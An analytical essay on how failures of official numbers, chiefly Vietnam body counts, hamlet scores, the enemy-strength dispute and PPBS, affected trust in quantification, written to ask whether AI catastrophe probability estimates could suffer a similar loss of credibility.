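# Failures of quantified policy analysis and the credibility of AI catastrophe estimates

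## How governments came to rely on numbers, and what it means to trust one

Quantified policy analysis is the use of numerical estimates to make or defend public decisions. A public works agency, for example, adds up what a dam will cost and what it will return. Governments, especially that of the United States, have relied on such estimates since the middle of the twentieth century. Several well-known estimates failed publicly, including the enemy body counts that the US military used to judge whether it was winning the Vietnam War, early accident estimates for nuclear reactors, and the safety figures that NASA managers gave for the space shuttle.

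Did those failures make people trust later numbers less, and could the same happen to estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill a large share of humanity? A backlash is a loss of credibility that spreads from one failed number to others of its kind. If backlashes are common, AI estimates may lose credibility because of other people's errors.

Trusting a number can mean believing that it is accurate, or accepting it as a fair basis for a decision because the people who produced it had to follow rules and could not change the result to suit themselves. A taxpayer may think the sum on a tax return absurd and still accept it, since everyone else's sum comes from the same rules. Statutes and budget records can show that officials kept using a number, but surveys, interviews or private papers are needed to show whether anyone believed it was accurate.

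### The kinds of number

Systems analysis is the comparison of alternative policies or weapons by their costs and effects, using explicit and mostly numerical models. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, developed it in the 1950s. For example, an air force might have $100 million to protect 100 bombers on the ground. If concrete shelters would let 60 bombers survive an attack and spreading the bombers over more airfields would let 50 survive, the analyst recommends shelters. This recommendation depends on a guess about the accuracy of enemy missiles. If the missiles are more accurate than the analyst assumed, shelters may save only 40 bombers, and spreading them out becomes the better choice. From 1961 the Pentagon tied its budget to such analyses through the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS), which civilian agencies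 adopted from 1965.

A metric is a number people use to judge progress or performance, such as a police department's clearance rate, which is the share of recorded crimes it solves. A metric describes what has already happened, so in principle people can check it against the facts.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money to decide whether it is worthwhile. Take a levee that costs $10 million and prevents $600,000 of flood damage a year for 50 years. Analysts discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth slightly less than a dollar today. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are worth about $15.4 million, or 1.5 times the cost. At 7%, they are worth about $8.3 million, which is less than the cost. The choice of rate has affected real projects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S.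 Army Corps of Engineers Projects* (2016), the executive branch applied a benefit-cost threshold at the 7% rate, and projects that fell below it might not get construction money even if Congress had authorised them.

A probability can be frequency-based or subjective. A frequency-based probability comes from counting how often something has happened in similar cases. If a river has flooded in 5 of the past 100 years, the chance of a flood next year is about 5%, provided that conditions such as upstream land use have not changed. A subjective probability states how strongly a person or group believes something will happen. An intelligence analyst who gives a 30% chance of a coup next year is making a judgment that no count of past cases settles. One can still test the analyst's calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Events given a 70% chance should happen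 about 70% of the time. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes, because a single 30% forecast is compatible with either a coup or no coup.

Almost all estimates of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities, because the event has never happened. Frequencies can be borrowed from other disasters or from the extinction of other species, but accepting the analogy is itself a judgement. Researchers therefore mostly ask AI scientists, or forecasters with good records on shorter-range questions, for their estimates. An individual's estimate is informally called p(doom). A few groups build step-by-step models as engineers do, but many of the inputs are still judgements. Outcomes can do little to correct these estimates. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and none occurs, that does not show the estimate was wrong, and after a catastrophe there might be few people left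 to check. An auditor can detect a false body count by looking for the bodies, but nobody can check a p(doom) that way. If these estimates lose credibility, it will more likely be because experts' figures vary widely, because the figures use different definitions and deadlines, or because the deadline of a near-term warning passes without incident.

### Distrust as a reason to quantify

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals bind themselves to rules of calculation when outsiders will not accept their judgement. This is a political explanation for the prestige of numbers in government, whereas the usual one is that officials copied the natural sciences. It gives reason to expect that when failures make people distrustful, governments will rely on numbers more.

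Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and maintains waterways. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, other officials in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, and the Corps had little need for standard methods. In 1936 Congress required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction. The rule was loose at first. According to Porter's *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), members of Congress on the oversight committees wanted projects for their own districts and did not press the Corps on its arithmetic.

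Electricity companies objected to public dams and railways objected to public canals. Both sent representatives to hearings, where they made the Army Corps of Engineers explain its sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest-rate assumptions. They won few of these fights, but afterwards the Corps found it much harder to defend its discretion. Rival agencies did the Corps more damage. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build on the Kings River in California, a presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and each method favoured the agency that used it. President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, Congress backed the Corps, and the open quarrel lasted more than a decade.

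After two federal agencies publicly produced contradictory cost-benefit answers to the same question, the government responded with more calculation. Under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget, and later of the courts, officials wrote uniform methods and hired academic economists to apply them. The agencies gave up some of their autonomy, and Porter regards the economists' resulting influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". People let economists influence decisions on the understanding that the economists were only following rules. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, Porter adds that many experts disliked the rules and, left to themselves, would have made adjustments and exceptions where those seemed sensible.

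French state engineers also calculated, and in the nineteenth century they were already putting money values on the benefits of public works that had no market price. They too faced pressure to turn their judgement into rules that anyone could apply, but they resisted it. Porter's explanation, as Hagendijk summarises it in a 1999 review of the book, is that they formed a professional elite firmly integrated into a centralised state. Their numbers therefore informed officials without binding them. Victorian actuaries in Britain similarly resisted government attempts to standardise insurance accounts. One of their main arguments, which Ravetz recounts in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), was that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly.

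Porter's comparison of France and the United States rests on a handful of cases that he selected, and the two states differ in much besides the security of their engineers. The sequence within the Corps is more persuasive, since the same agency with the same duties standardised its numbers only after rivals attacked them. But the attackers were companies and other agencies with something to gain. Livingstone, in *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People*, quotes Porter as attributing the rise of cost-benefit analysis to "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust". The Corps story documents the bureaucratic conflict well, but the public distrust much less. It shows that officials under attack used more figures, but not whether anyone came to believe the new figures more than the old.

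### Pressure, omission and distance

Porter explains why governments adopt numbers. Other writers have tried to explain why the numbers then go wrong.

Goodhart's law holds that when a metric becomes a target, people change their behaviour and the metric no longer measures what it did. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, stated an early version, about the control of money, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had chosen certain measures of the money supply as targets because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he allows that the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed such relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. A governor of the Bank of Canada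 reputedly remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." Goodhart says he intended his law as a humorous, throwaway line. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, clarifies that the law concerns genuine statistical patterns, which depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected and can vanish when those institutions change.

Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had independently reached a similar conclusion. Campbell's law says that the more heavily people use a social metric for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Police clearance rates, which measure the share of recorded crimes that are solved, illustrate both effects. Police under pressure could raise the rate by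 not recording complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Both practices improved the clearance rate while making justice worse. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the answers to the test, and it took an outside evaluator to discover this.

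Campbell also observed that people in the Chicago area distrusted the city's voting figures, which elaborate safeguards protected, and trusted its census figures, which had few safeguards. He thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs and money, so people had reasons to cheat, while until recently nobody had used the local census for political decisions. If so, the public can judge a number sensibly by asking who gains from it, without understanding the method. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that the census and the cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, so distortion is a tendency that some institutions resist.

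Neither law was written with forecasts in mind. Both might also apply to subjective probabilities, if pressure on estimators led them to shift their figures towards what an employer, a funder or an audience wants to hear. This is a conjecture and needs its own evidence.

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described a different fault, ignoring what is hard to measure. He was criticizing the management style of Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, and the fault is now called the McNamara fallacy. Managers begin by measuring what is easy to measure, which is harmless. They then disregard what they can't easily measure, presume that it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* credits this account to a 1971 magazine article. In a longer version, which Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* dates to 1972, managers at the second step may instead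 give the unmeasured thing an arbitrary number. People often make a similar complaint about subjective probabilities, that they present a feeling as a measurement. Yankelovich's account is a businessman's warning with no study behind it, but practitioners have taken it seriously. The World Bank now advises people who measure public administration to protect room for judgement, because staff will have a reason to neglect whatever isn't counted.

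In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how engineers and the military established the accuracy of nuclear missiles. *The Certainty Trough* (1998) returns to one of the book's ideas, a curve that plots people's uncertainty about a number against their distance from its production. The engineers who build and test a guidance system have doubts because they know its shortcuts and untested assumptions. Programme managers and commanders, who are loyal to the missile but have not done the tests, have the fewest doubts and sit at the bottom of the trough. Uncertainty is highest among people who are hostile to the programme or committed to a rival weapon such as the bomber. The curve is schematic, based on a historical study of one technology rather than on measured levels of confidence. Even so, it is a reason not to read a minister's assurance as the view of the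 people who did the calculation.

### Audiences and outcomes

These theories describe different groups. Experts and officials produce numbers or work closely with them, so they can learn of a failure in detail. Some institutions must use numbers because their rules require it. After 1936 the Corps had to report a ratio of benefits to costs whether or not its staff believed in it, and only a change in the law could end that requirement. The public sees most official numbers in the news, if at all, and may judge them by the reputation of whoever quotes them. We can therefore infer little about one group from evidence about another. For example, a law requiring cost-benefit analysis does not show that the public trusts it, and opinion polls are not evidence of what a regulator will do.

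After a failure, people may abandon the number, or repair it by changing the method or admitting its limits. The number and others like it may also spread with the fault uncorrected. Ravetz saw repair in environmental risk assessment, where critics argued openly about the values and assumptions in the calculations. In his view, the field grew stronger for not hiding its weaknesses. If an army drops one metric while its ministry adopts a dozen new ones, that is not a backlash against quantification.

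| Theory | What to expect after a public failure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backlash | People doubt other numbers of the same kind, and officials use fewer of them | Belief and use hold steady or rise |
| Porter | Agencies under attack adopt stricter rules and more numbers, while secure elites keep their discretion | Agencies under attack drop calculation and regain freedom of judgement |
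| Goodhart and Campbell | A replacement metric decays too, if jobs or money depend on it | A high-stakes metric stays accurate for years without outside checks |
| Yankelovich | Users discover the failure late, because the warning signs were of a kind that they did not count | Officials act early on evidence that has no number attached |
| MacKenzie | Managers and other users lose confidence sharply, while producers, who had doubts already, change their minds less | Producers had been as confident as users before the failure |

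Porter's theory and the simple idea of backlash can both be true. After a scandal, citizens might believe an agency's figures less, and the agency might respond by publishing more of them. Growth in the use of numbers is therefore weak evidence that nobody lost faith in them. To support Porter's theory in particular, the growth would have to follow the failure and be greatest in the agencies whose judgement outsiders had challenged. If numbers spread just as quickly through agencies that nobody had attacked, cheaper computers or fashion would explain the growth equally well.

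## Case history: body counts and hamlet scores in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line, so American commanders could not judge progress by ground taken and used other measures instead. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a dissertation by a serving army officer, corrects the common belief that they relied only on the number of enemy dead. Headquarters also tracked air strikes, road security, lost weapons and, in one briefing, 167 million propaganda leaflets. In 1966, though, the number of enemy killed mattered most, because American strategy depended on it.

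That strategy was attrition, which means wearing an army down faster than it can recover. General William Westmoreland led the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon. He was fighting the Viet Cong, communist insurgents in South Vietnam, and regular troops from North Vietnam. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave him several goals for the year, including a larger share of South Vietnamese living in secure areas. Westmoreland gave priority to another of these goals, which was to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could put new men into the field. Once enemy losses exceeded replacements, at the "crossover point," the enemy's army would shrink and the South Vietnamese government could win control of the villages, a task Americans called pacification.

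### How a body count reached Washington

To find the crossover point, MACV needed to know how many men the enemy had, was losing and was adding. Only the losses left evidence that American soldiers could see. After a fight, they searched the ground and counted the bodies. Under MACV's 1966 rules they could count any dead male of fighting age, and anyone else known to have carried arms, but not "probable" kills. Units reported their counts up the chain of command to Saigon, where MACV announced totals to the press and included them in monthly progress reports.

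Errors could enter at each step. Soldiers rarely marked corpses, so two units could count the same one. Units could also count a dead farmer of military age as an enemy soldier. When artillery left no bodies to count, officers sometimes accepted a count of canteens instead. Once reported, estimates made from the air and numbers invented under pressure looked the same as physical counts. When a siege of a Special Forces camp near Pleiku ended in late 1965, MACV's chief of staff demanded a body count for a briefing. The defenders had not yet left the camp. By the time its commander, Major Charles Beckwith, reported 40 enemy dead, officials in Saigon had announced five times as many.

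Commanders also had reasons to want a high number. The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest in which a platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count" and lost 500 for each of its own men killed. In October 1966 McNamara visited a division and was visibly displeased that its count was lower than another unit's. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts an exchange Kinnard overheard in Vietnam. A colonel commanding a brigade said the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and a general replied that brigade commanders weren't hard to find. Analysts in the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis noted that nobody was penalized for overstating enemy losses, whereas a low figure led to sharp questions about American casualties. Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become less reliable under these conditions.

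### How a small overcount reverses the conclusion

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the enemy has 250,000 soldiers, adds 7,500 a month and loses 7,000 a month. Its army grows by 500 a month and reaches 256,000 after a year. If American units overstate enemy losses by 20%, MACV records 8,400 losses a month, calculates that the enemy is shrinking by 900 a month, and expects to face 239,200 soldiers at the end of the year. Its staff would announce that the war had passed the crossover point even though the enemy was still growing.

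An overcount of just over 7% would reverse the conclusion here. Whether the crossover point was reached depends on a small difference between two large numbers, so an error that hardly matters in the history of one battle can change the answer for the whole war.

The disagreement over the real figures was much larger than 7%. The Office of Systems Analysis put enemy deaths 29% below MACV's count for 1966 and 34% below it for 1967. The analysts could not tell how much of the gap came from double counting, false reports or dead civilians. Several other studies concluded that the counts were probably conservative, so the size of the error remains uncertain. But MACV's own figures should have worried its staff. MACV reported 57,000 enemy deaths in the first half of 1966, yet in August it estimated that the enemy had 282,000 troops, 52,000 more than in January. Either the enemy was replacing its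 losses easily or at least one of the figures was wrong.

### How advisers' answers became letter grades

Enemy deaths did not show who governed the villages. In the autumn of 1966 McNamara asked the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for a better way to measure pacification, and the Hamlet Evaluation System began operating in January 1967. Each month more than 250 American district advisers graded the hamlets in their areas, 37 each on average. They gave each hamlet a letter from E (worst) to A (best) on 18 indicators, including Viet Cong military and political activity, local defences, health, education and the economy, and a computer combined the letters into one grade. Government officials spent their nights outside E hamlets for safety, but they lived in A hamlets, where the Viet Cong's fighters and political agents had gone and people's welfare needs were met.

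MACV could report what share of the population lived in secure hamlets. Pacific Command, the headquarters above MACV, put the figure at 66% at the end of 1967. It acknowledged that the South Vietnamese government's estimate differed but used the American one, which was higher.

The grades looked more objective than they were. One observer guessed that 99% of army advisers lacked the language or cultural knowledge to understand what was happening in their own districts. They depended on interpreters and on local officials, some of whom expected the Viet Cong to be there long after the Americans left. The worksheet also gave advisers little room to assess whether people were changing sides, which Robert Komer, who ran the US pacification programme, considered the essence of the task.

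Officers also faced pressure not to lower hamlet grades. After the enemy destroyed a South Vietnamese platoon nearby, a newly arrived lieutenant lowered his hamlets' security ratings, and several colonels summoned him to explain. Another officer who had reported a decline said it might be "a long time in hell before I downgrade another hamlet". In May 1967, after a briefing on the system, Westmoreland wrote in his journal that reports had again been distorted on the optimistic side. MACV nevertheless gave the results to the press before confirming that they were reliable.

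### What the generals said afterwards

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had been MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966–67, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. He promised them anonymity. According to Jones (2026), 64% completed it, or about 110 men, though the bookseller World of Books gives the response rate as 67%. Of those who answered, 61% said body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio, the ratio of enemy to American deaths, a "misleading device to estimate progress". Kinnard later told a newspaper that the 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", which is stronger than the wording Jones reports from Kinnard's book.

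Some generals added written comments. One, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief" (removal from command). The generals thought better of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which three-quarters said had weaknesses but was about as good as anyone could have devised. They were comparing it with possible alternatives, not judging its accuracy.

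The survey is good evidence that distrust of the body count was common among the men who had used it, but weaker evidence of what they believed during the war, because it was conducted after American troops had left and more than a third of those surveyed did not respond. Generals may also remember their own conduct too favorably. Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he neither knew nor cared much what his division's body count was. That division ran the platoon contest, though perhaps not under him.

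### The dispute over enemy strength

Wartime documents are better evidence of what officials knew at the time, and some of the most revealing concern the size of the enemy's forces. MACV put the total in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. Many CIA analysts thought it was closer to 500,000, and their most persistent researcher, Sam Adams, had arrived at 600,000 by December 1966. Most of the disagreement was over irregulars, the part-time guerrillas and village militia. MACV estimated that there were 100,000 to 120,000 of them. CIA estimators, working from captured documents and other evidence, thought there were 250,000 to 300,000.

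In an official history for the CIA, Harold Ford found that MACV had several reasons to resist a higher estimate of enemy strength. It relied heavily on South Vietnamese sources and made little use of intercepted radio signals. Its officers argued that the irregulars were hard to classify and of little military importance. But a higher estimate would also have cast doubt on the claim that the crossover point was near, and it would have brought very bad press. In August 1967 General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, warned in a cable that journalists would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from a figure above 420,000 when MACV had been giving them about 299,000. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, whose section produced MACV's estimate, privately told a CIA analyst that he agreed with the estimate of 500,000 but could not go above 300,000.

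In September 1967 the CIA sent a team to Saigon to settle the matter. Its leader, George Carver, cabled home that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders". Three days later he gave in. The agreed estimate had 249,000 soldiers, listed 85,000 political cadres separately, and gave no number for the militia. This made the attrition figures inconsistent, because MACV counted dead militiamen as enemy losses without including living ones in the enemy's strength.

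Scholars still disagree about how much of this was dishonest. The political scientist James Wirtz has argued that the two sides defined combatants differently. The historian Edwin Moïse rejects this, citing the many military intelligence officers who later testified that superiors had made them produce estimates they did not believe. Their testimony emerged through a 1982 CBS documentary and Westmoreland's libel suit over it. Moïse also faults the documentary for implying that MACV had deceived President Lyndon Johnson, who seems to have known much of what MACV supposedly hid from him.

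### Bad data, bad analysis or ignored advice

Accurate data would not have rescued the strategy, though corrupted data are an obvious explanation for the failure. In the autumn of 1966 American troops fought the Viet Cong's 9th Division in Tay Ninh province, near Cambodia, and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. The division withdrew towards its Cambodian bases, and when the Americans left, the Viet Cong returned. Even if the figure was right, the insurgents had kept their political hold on the villages. Late that year, McNamara argued that MACV was unlikely to break the enemy's morale even if its attrition figures were accurate.

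The analysis was therefore also at fault. Daddis attributes this to officers who had little idea how to judge success against an insurgency, and to a command that never settled on a clear strategy to measure progress against. MACV responded by collecting everything. The army in Vietnam produced 14,000 pounds of reports a day, and one briefing for Westmoreland included 65 charts. *Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable 2012), a RAND study of Vietnam and Afghanistan, blames the centralised, quantitative method of assessment itself. It recommends "contextual assessment", which keeps judgements tied to local conditions. If Daddis is right, a few well-chosen metrics linked to a clear aim might have worked, but Connable's argument makes any totals compiled at headquarters suspect.

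But some officials used numbers to analyse the war well. The Office of Systems Analysis, which also reviewed military budgets under PPBS, found that the enemy could control its own losses. The communists started 88% of the engagements, according to one army report, and could withdraw and wait when casualties rose. Adding American troops would not push enemy losses past the crossover point, because the enemy could respond by fighting less. Major General William DePuy, who had been delighted with the results in Tay Ninh, later came to the same view, saying that the communists "metered out their casualties".

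Part of this account comes from a 1971 book by Alain Enthoven, who ran the office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, who both had a reason to say their office got the war right. But the office had already reported in May 1967 that how well the enemy could limit its losses depended on its control over the pace of the fighting. That was eight months before the Tet Offensive, the enemy's surprise attack across South Vietnam, so the argument was not hindsight. The report also complicates the McNamara fallacy, the idea that people who rely on numbers miss what they can't count, because specialists in numbers were among the first to see that they could not answer the question from the body count.

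Westmoreland doubted his staff's attrition data more than once in 1966 but did not change the reporting system. At the end of that year, Johnson and McNamara intervened to push for a strategy of pacification, but they did not change the metrics.

The archival study *I Made Mistakes* draws on White House recordings and the secret diaries of John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides. Its chapter *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* reports that McNamara warned Johnson in March 1965 that the enemy could match any increase in American and South Vietnamese troops. He had little faith that escalation would succeed militarily, but he supported it because he expected negotiations to end the war quickly. He saw his job as finding the means to carry out a policy that others had set, and defending it loyally. His memoranda are an unreliable guide to his views because his office wrote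 many of them on the assumption that they might leak.

The study's *Conclusion* therefore rejects the picture of McNamara as a naive optimist. He privately believed that the United States should never have taken on a combat role. CIA records also support this view. In 1966 he commissioned a study from the agency that doubted American measures would deter North Vietnam, and in April 1967 he asked it for regular estimates of enemy strength that did not depend on MACV. Yet he pressed commanders for higher body counts. He also drew up budgets that falsely assumed the war would end by 30 June each year, which hid its cost from Congress. *Thoughts Engendered by Robert McNamara's In Retrospect*, Ford's response to McNamara's 1995 memoir, found his account of this history ambiguous. Better evidence of McNamara's doubts makes him look less gullible but more to blame, because he knew more than he told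 the public.

The White House cannot blame the data alone, because Johnson decided to continue on the existing course after McNamara advised against it in a November 1967 memorandum.

### What people stopped believing

Reporters had doubted the numbers for some time. In June 1966 Charles Mohr of *The New York Times* wrote that, statistically, "the war has been won several times already". He thought the figures were meaningless on their own, even if they were accurate. Several critics inside the government rejected particular numbers but still trusted measurement and wanted better metrics. In 1966 one contractor proposed tracking trade patterns and the success of tax collection, on the theory that an insurgency's control of an area would affect the local economy.

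Public support for the war was also falling before the numbers were discredited. In September 1967 a poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed the war than supported it. Johnson then ordered officials to "search urgently for occasions to present sound evidence of progress". Komer, Westmoreland and the ambassador in Saigon supplied it, and in November Westmoreland gave the National Press Club what he later called his most optimistic appraisal up to then. The enemy launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968.

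The offensive was a military defeat for the communists, but it badly damaged the credibility of American officials. In February the television anchor Walter Cronkite spoke of being "too often disappointed by the optimism of the American leaders". In March *The New York Times* published leaked documents about the dispute over enemy strength. Cronkite criticized the leaders who had made the promises and hardly mentioned the body count, though two years of reports of enemy dead had helped make those promises sound plausible. This evidence suggests that many Americans lost confidence that officials would tell them the truth about the war. The numbers lost credibility because officials had used them to support their claims.

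One case cannot show how far that distrust spread or how long it lasted. Casualties were rising, the war was costing $2 billion a month, and victory seemed no closer, so support might have collapsed even if every body count had been accurate. Cronkite's words and the September poll also don't show whether people who disbelieved MACV came to doubt figures from other agencies, such as the Census Bureau or the Atomic Energy Commission. The record is much clearer about how false counts went uncorrected. Officers had reasons to inflate them, their superiors had reasons to accept them, and those who knew better mostly objected in private.

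The military continued to use such numbers after the failure. MACV kept the same metrics in 1968 after Abrams replaced Westmoreland, though Abrams thought the security of the population was a better measure than the body count. More than thirty years later, in Afghanistan, the armed forces again assessed a counterinsurgency by the centralised, quantitative methods that Connable criticised.

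## Administrative record: systems analysis after Vietnam

In 1971 the White House stopped requiring PPBS from civilian agencies, most of which had little to do with the war. The Pentagon, where McNamara had introduced PPBS, kept it, and a version still governed the defence budget in the 2020s. This does not fit the claim that the body counts discredited official numbers in general. If they had, PPBS should have been in trouble early, because the analysts who ran it were the best-known advocates of calculation in government.

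### From an objective to a budget line

Before 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff planned the armed forces and the Pentagon's comptroller handled the money, largely separately. According to Lofgren (2017), in *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition*, Charles Hitch, the RAND economist who became McNamara's comptroller, complained that this left each secretary a few weeks a year to make major decisions without adequate information. Hitch's remedy was to budget by mission. An ordinary budget has a line for military personnel, but Hitch wanted to know the whole cost of a mission such as air defence, so that the secretary could compare different ways of doing it. *Civilian Control*, a chapter of *I Made Mistakes*, quotes McNamara's reasoning that strategy derives from foreign policy, forces from strategy, and budgets from forces.

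Enthoven and Smith's 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?*, describes planning for the nuclear force under this system. The objective was to deter a Soviet attack by being able to survive one and do unacceptable damage in return. Stating the objective this way made weapons from different services competitors. The Air Force wanted a new bomber, the B-70. The alternatives were the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile and the Air Force's own Minuteman missile, housed in scattered concrete silos.

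Analysts asked what each weapon would cost and how many would survive an attack. A few missiles could destroy many bombers because the bombers sat on a small number of bases, but the Soviets would need several missiles to destroy one Minuteman. In *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, a 1980s American Heritage interview, Enthoven recalls the Air Force arguing that commanders could launch bombers on warning and call them back after a false alarm. His office answered that commanders had to launch the bombers on warning because they were so vulnerable on the ground.

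The analysts decided how many missiles to buy by plotting damage against cost. Enthoven and Smith estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill 74 million people and destroy 76% of its industry. Doubling the number would raise deaths to 96 million but industrial damage only to 77%, because the first 400 would already have hit nearly everything worth hitting. Enthoven called this a "flat-of-the-curve" argument. In a draft memorandum for the president dated 1 November 1965, *Recommended FY67-71 SRF*, McNamara recommended holding the Minuteman force at 1,000 and equipping all of it with improved models by the 1972 fiscal year. The comptroller's staff entered such decisions, once approved, in a five-year programme with yearly costs, and the first year's costs went into the budget request to Congress. A service that wanted something different had to submit a formal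 change proposal. The Bureau of the Budget reported that the paperwork was slowing the system down.

The number of missiles depended on politics as well as the curve. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam reported that White House aides told President Kennedy 450 missiles would do as well as the 950 McNamara was requesting. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress. Analysis alone was not enough to cancel the B-70 either. According to Fay (2016), in *Rationalizing McNamara's Legacy*, the House Armed Services Committee backed down only after Kennedy himself intervened.

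### Why civilian agencies dropped PPBS

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered the rest of the government to adopt the system. Agencies had to write programme memoranda comparing alternatives, carry out special studies and project their costs several years ahead.

The Agency for International Development, which ran foreign aid, was unusually well prepared. Its administrator, William Gaud, told senators in July 1968 that the order had come "not as a shock, but as a fillip", because the agency already planned country by country. He said the latest review had cut about $800 million from the requests of field missions. But he added that cuts of that size were not unusual and that the review procedure already existed when he arrived in 1961, so PPBS can't explain much of the reduction. About a quarter of the agency's money served more immediate political and security aims, mostly in Vietnam,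 and he found formal analysis of little use for that spending.

Gaud was testifying to a subcommittee under Henry Jackson, the Washington Democrat, whose hearings on PPBS had begun in 1967. In his opening statement, printed in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Planning-Programming-Budgeting* (1968), Jackson gave three reasons for caution about extending the system to foreign affairs. First, defence planners work years ahead with things they can at least partly count, while diplomats must respond quickly and weigh intangibles. Second, a search for "quantitative surrogates for qualitative judgments" could produce useless paperwork and, worse, distort the issues. Third, the Secretary of State only partly controlled the agencies that a single foreign affairs budget would have to cover.

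Jackson's inquiry included both supporters and critics of systems analysis. Enthoven testified twice in the autumn of 1967, according to Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Planning, programming, budgeting* (1967). He compared systems analysis to medicine in the late nineteenth century, which had just begun to do more good than harm. The subcommittee also commissioned a memorandum, *Planning, programming, budgeting, uses and abuses of analysis*, from Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became Secretary of Defense. In 1969 it reprinted Wildavsky's *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, the most damaging academic attack on PPBS.

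Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made two main arguments, one of them about politics. He wrote in 1961 that the crucial question in budgeting is whose preferences will prevail, in a passage that opens *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting* (1994). In Wildavsky (1967), *PPBS*, he distinguished meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost, which he called "pure efficiency", from altering the objective to suit the money available. An analyst who alters the objective is making policy. A school programme, for example, may be meant to teach reading, keep teenagers out of trouble and desegregate a district. An unelected analyst who picks one of those as the objective has already decided much of the question.

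Wildavsky also argued that the task was impossible. White (1971) reports in *The Impact of Management Science on Political Decision Making* that Wildavsky held that no one knew how to do PPBS. Programme budgeting requires planners to know how spending in each area produces results there and how the areas affect one another. A similar passage, reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020), says this knowledge is beyond "individual or collective human capacity" and that programme budgeting has failed everywhere. Wildavsky thought defence had been a misleading model because RAND had spent years studying its problems and McNamara wanted the results, whereas officials elsewhere filled in forms.

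Wildavsky objected to PPBS as a budget procedure, not to analysis itself. He wanted to separate analysis from the annual budget, where deadlines and paperwork were ruining it, and he feared that PPBS would give all policy analysis a bad name.

Allen Schick gave a more mundane explanation in *A Death in the Bureaucracy* (1973), the best-known post-mortem. Analysts and budget examiners worked side by side but had little contact. The budget still went to Congress agency by agency, in the old categories, so officials could ignore the programme memoranda without consequence. Johnson had also imposed the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) on every agency at once, with too few trained people and too little data. PPBS ended without an announcement. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had replaced the Bureau of the Budget, told agencies in a routine memorandum that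 they no longer had to submit the PPBS documents.

If Schick was right, a slower and better-staffed PPBS might have worked. David Novick, who had promoted programme budgeting at RAND, partly agreed. In *Program Analysis Revisited* (1971), he named recruiting and training analysts as the largest single problem. He also admitted that managers rarely asked for analysis except in a crisis, which is closer to Wildavsky's view. The Pentagon had the staff, the data and a willing secretary, so its success with PPBS doesn't show whether the system could work in a welfare department.

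Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, objected to systems analysis wherever people used it. Her *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) drew on a mid-1960s experiment in which California paid four aerospace companies about $100,000 each to study crime, waste, transport and government information. The companies had little experience in these fields. Hoos argued that the analyst decides where a "system" begins and ends, keeps the parts that can be counted, and then presents the result as if it followed from the facts alone. People with long experience of prisons or sewers lose influence to modelers. When a study fails, the analysts can always blame the data or the client.

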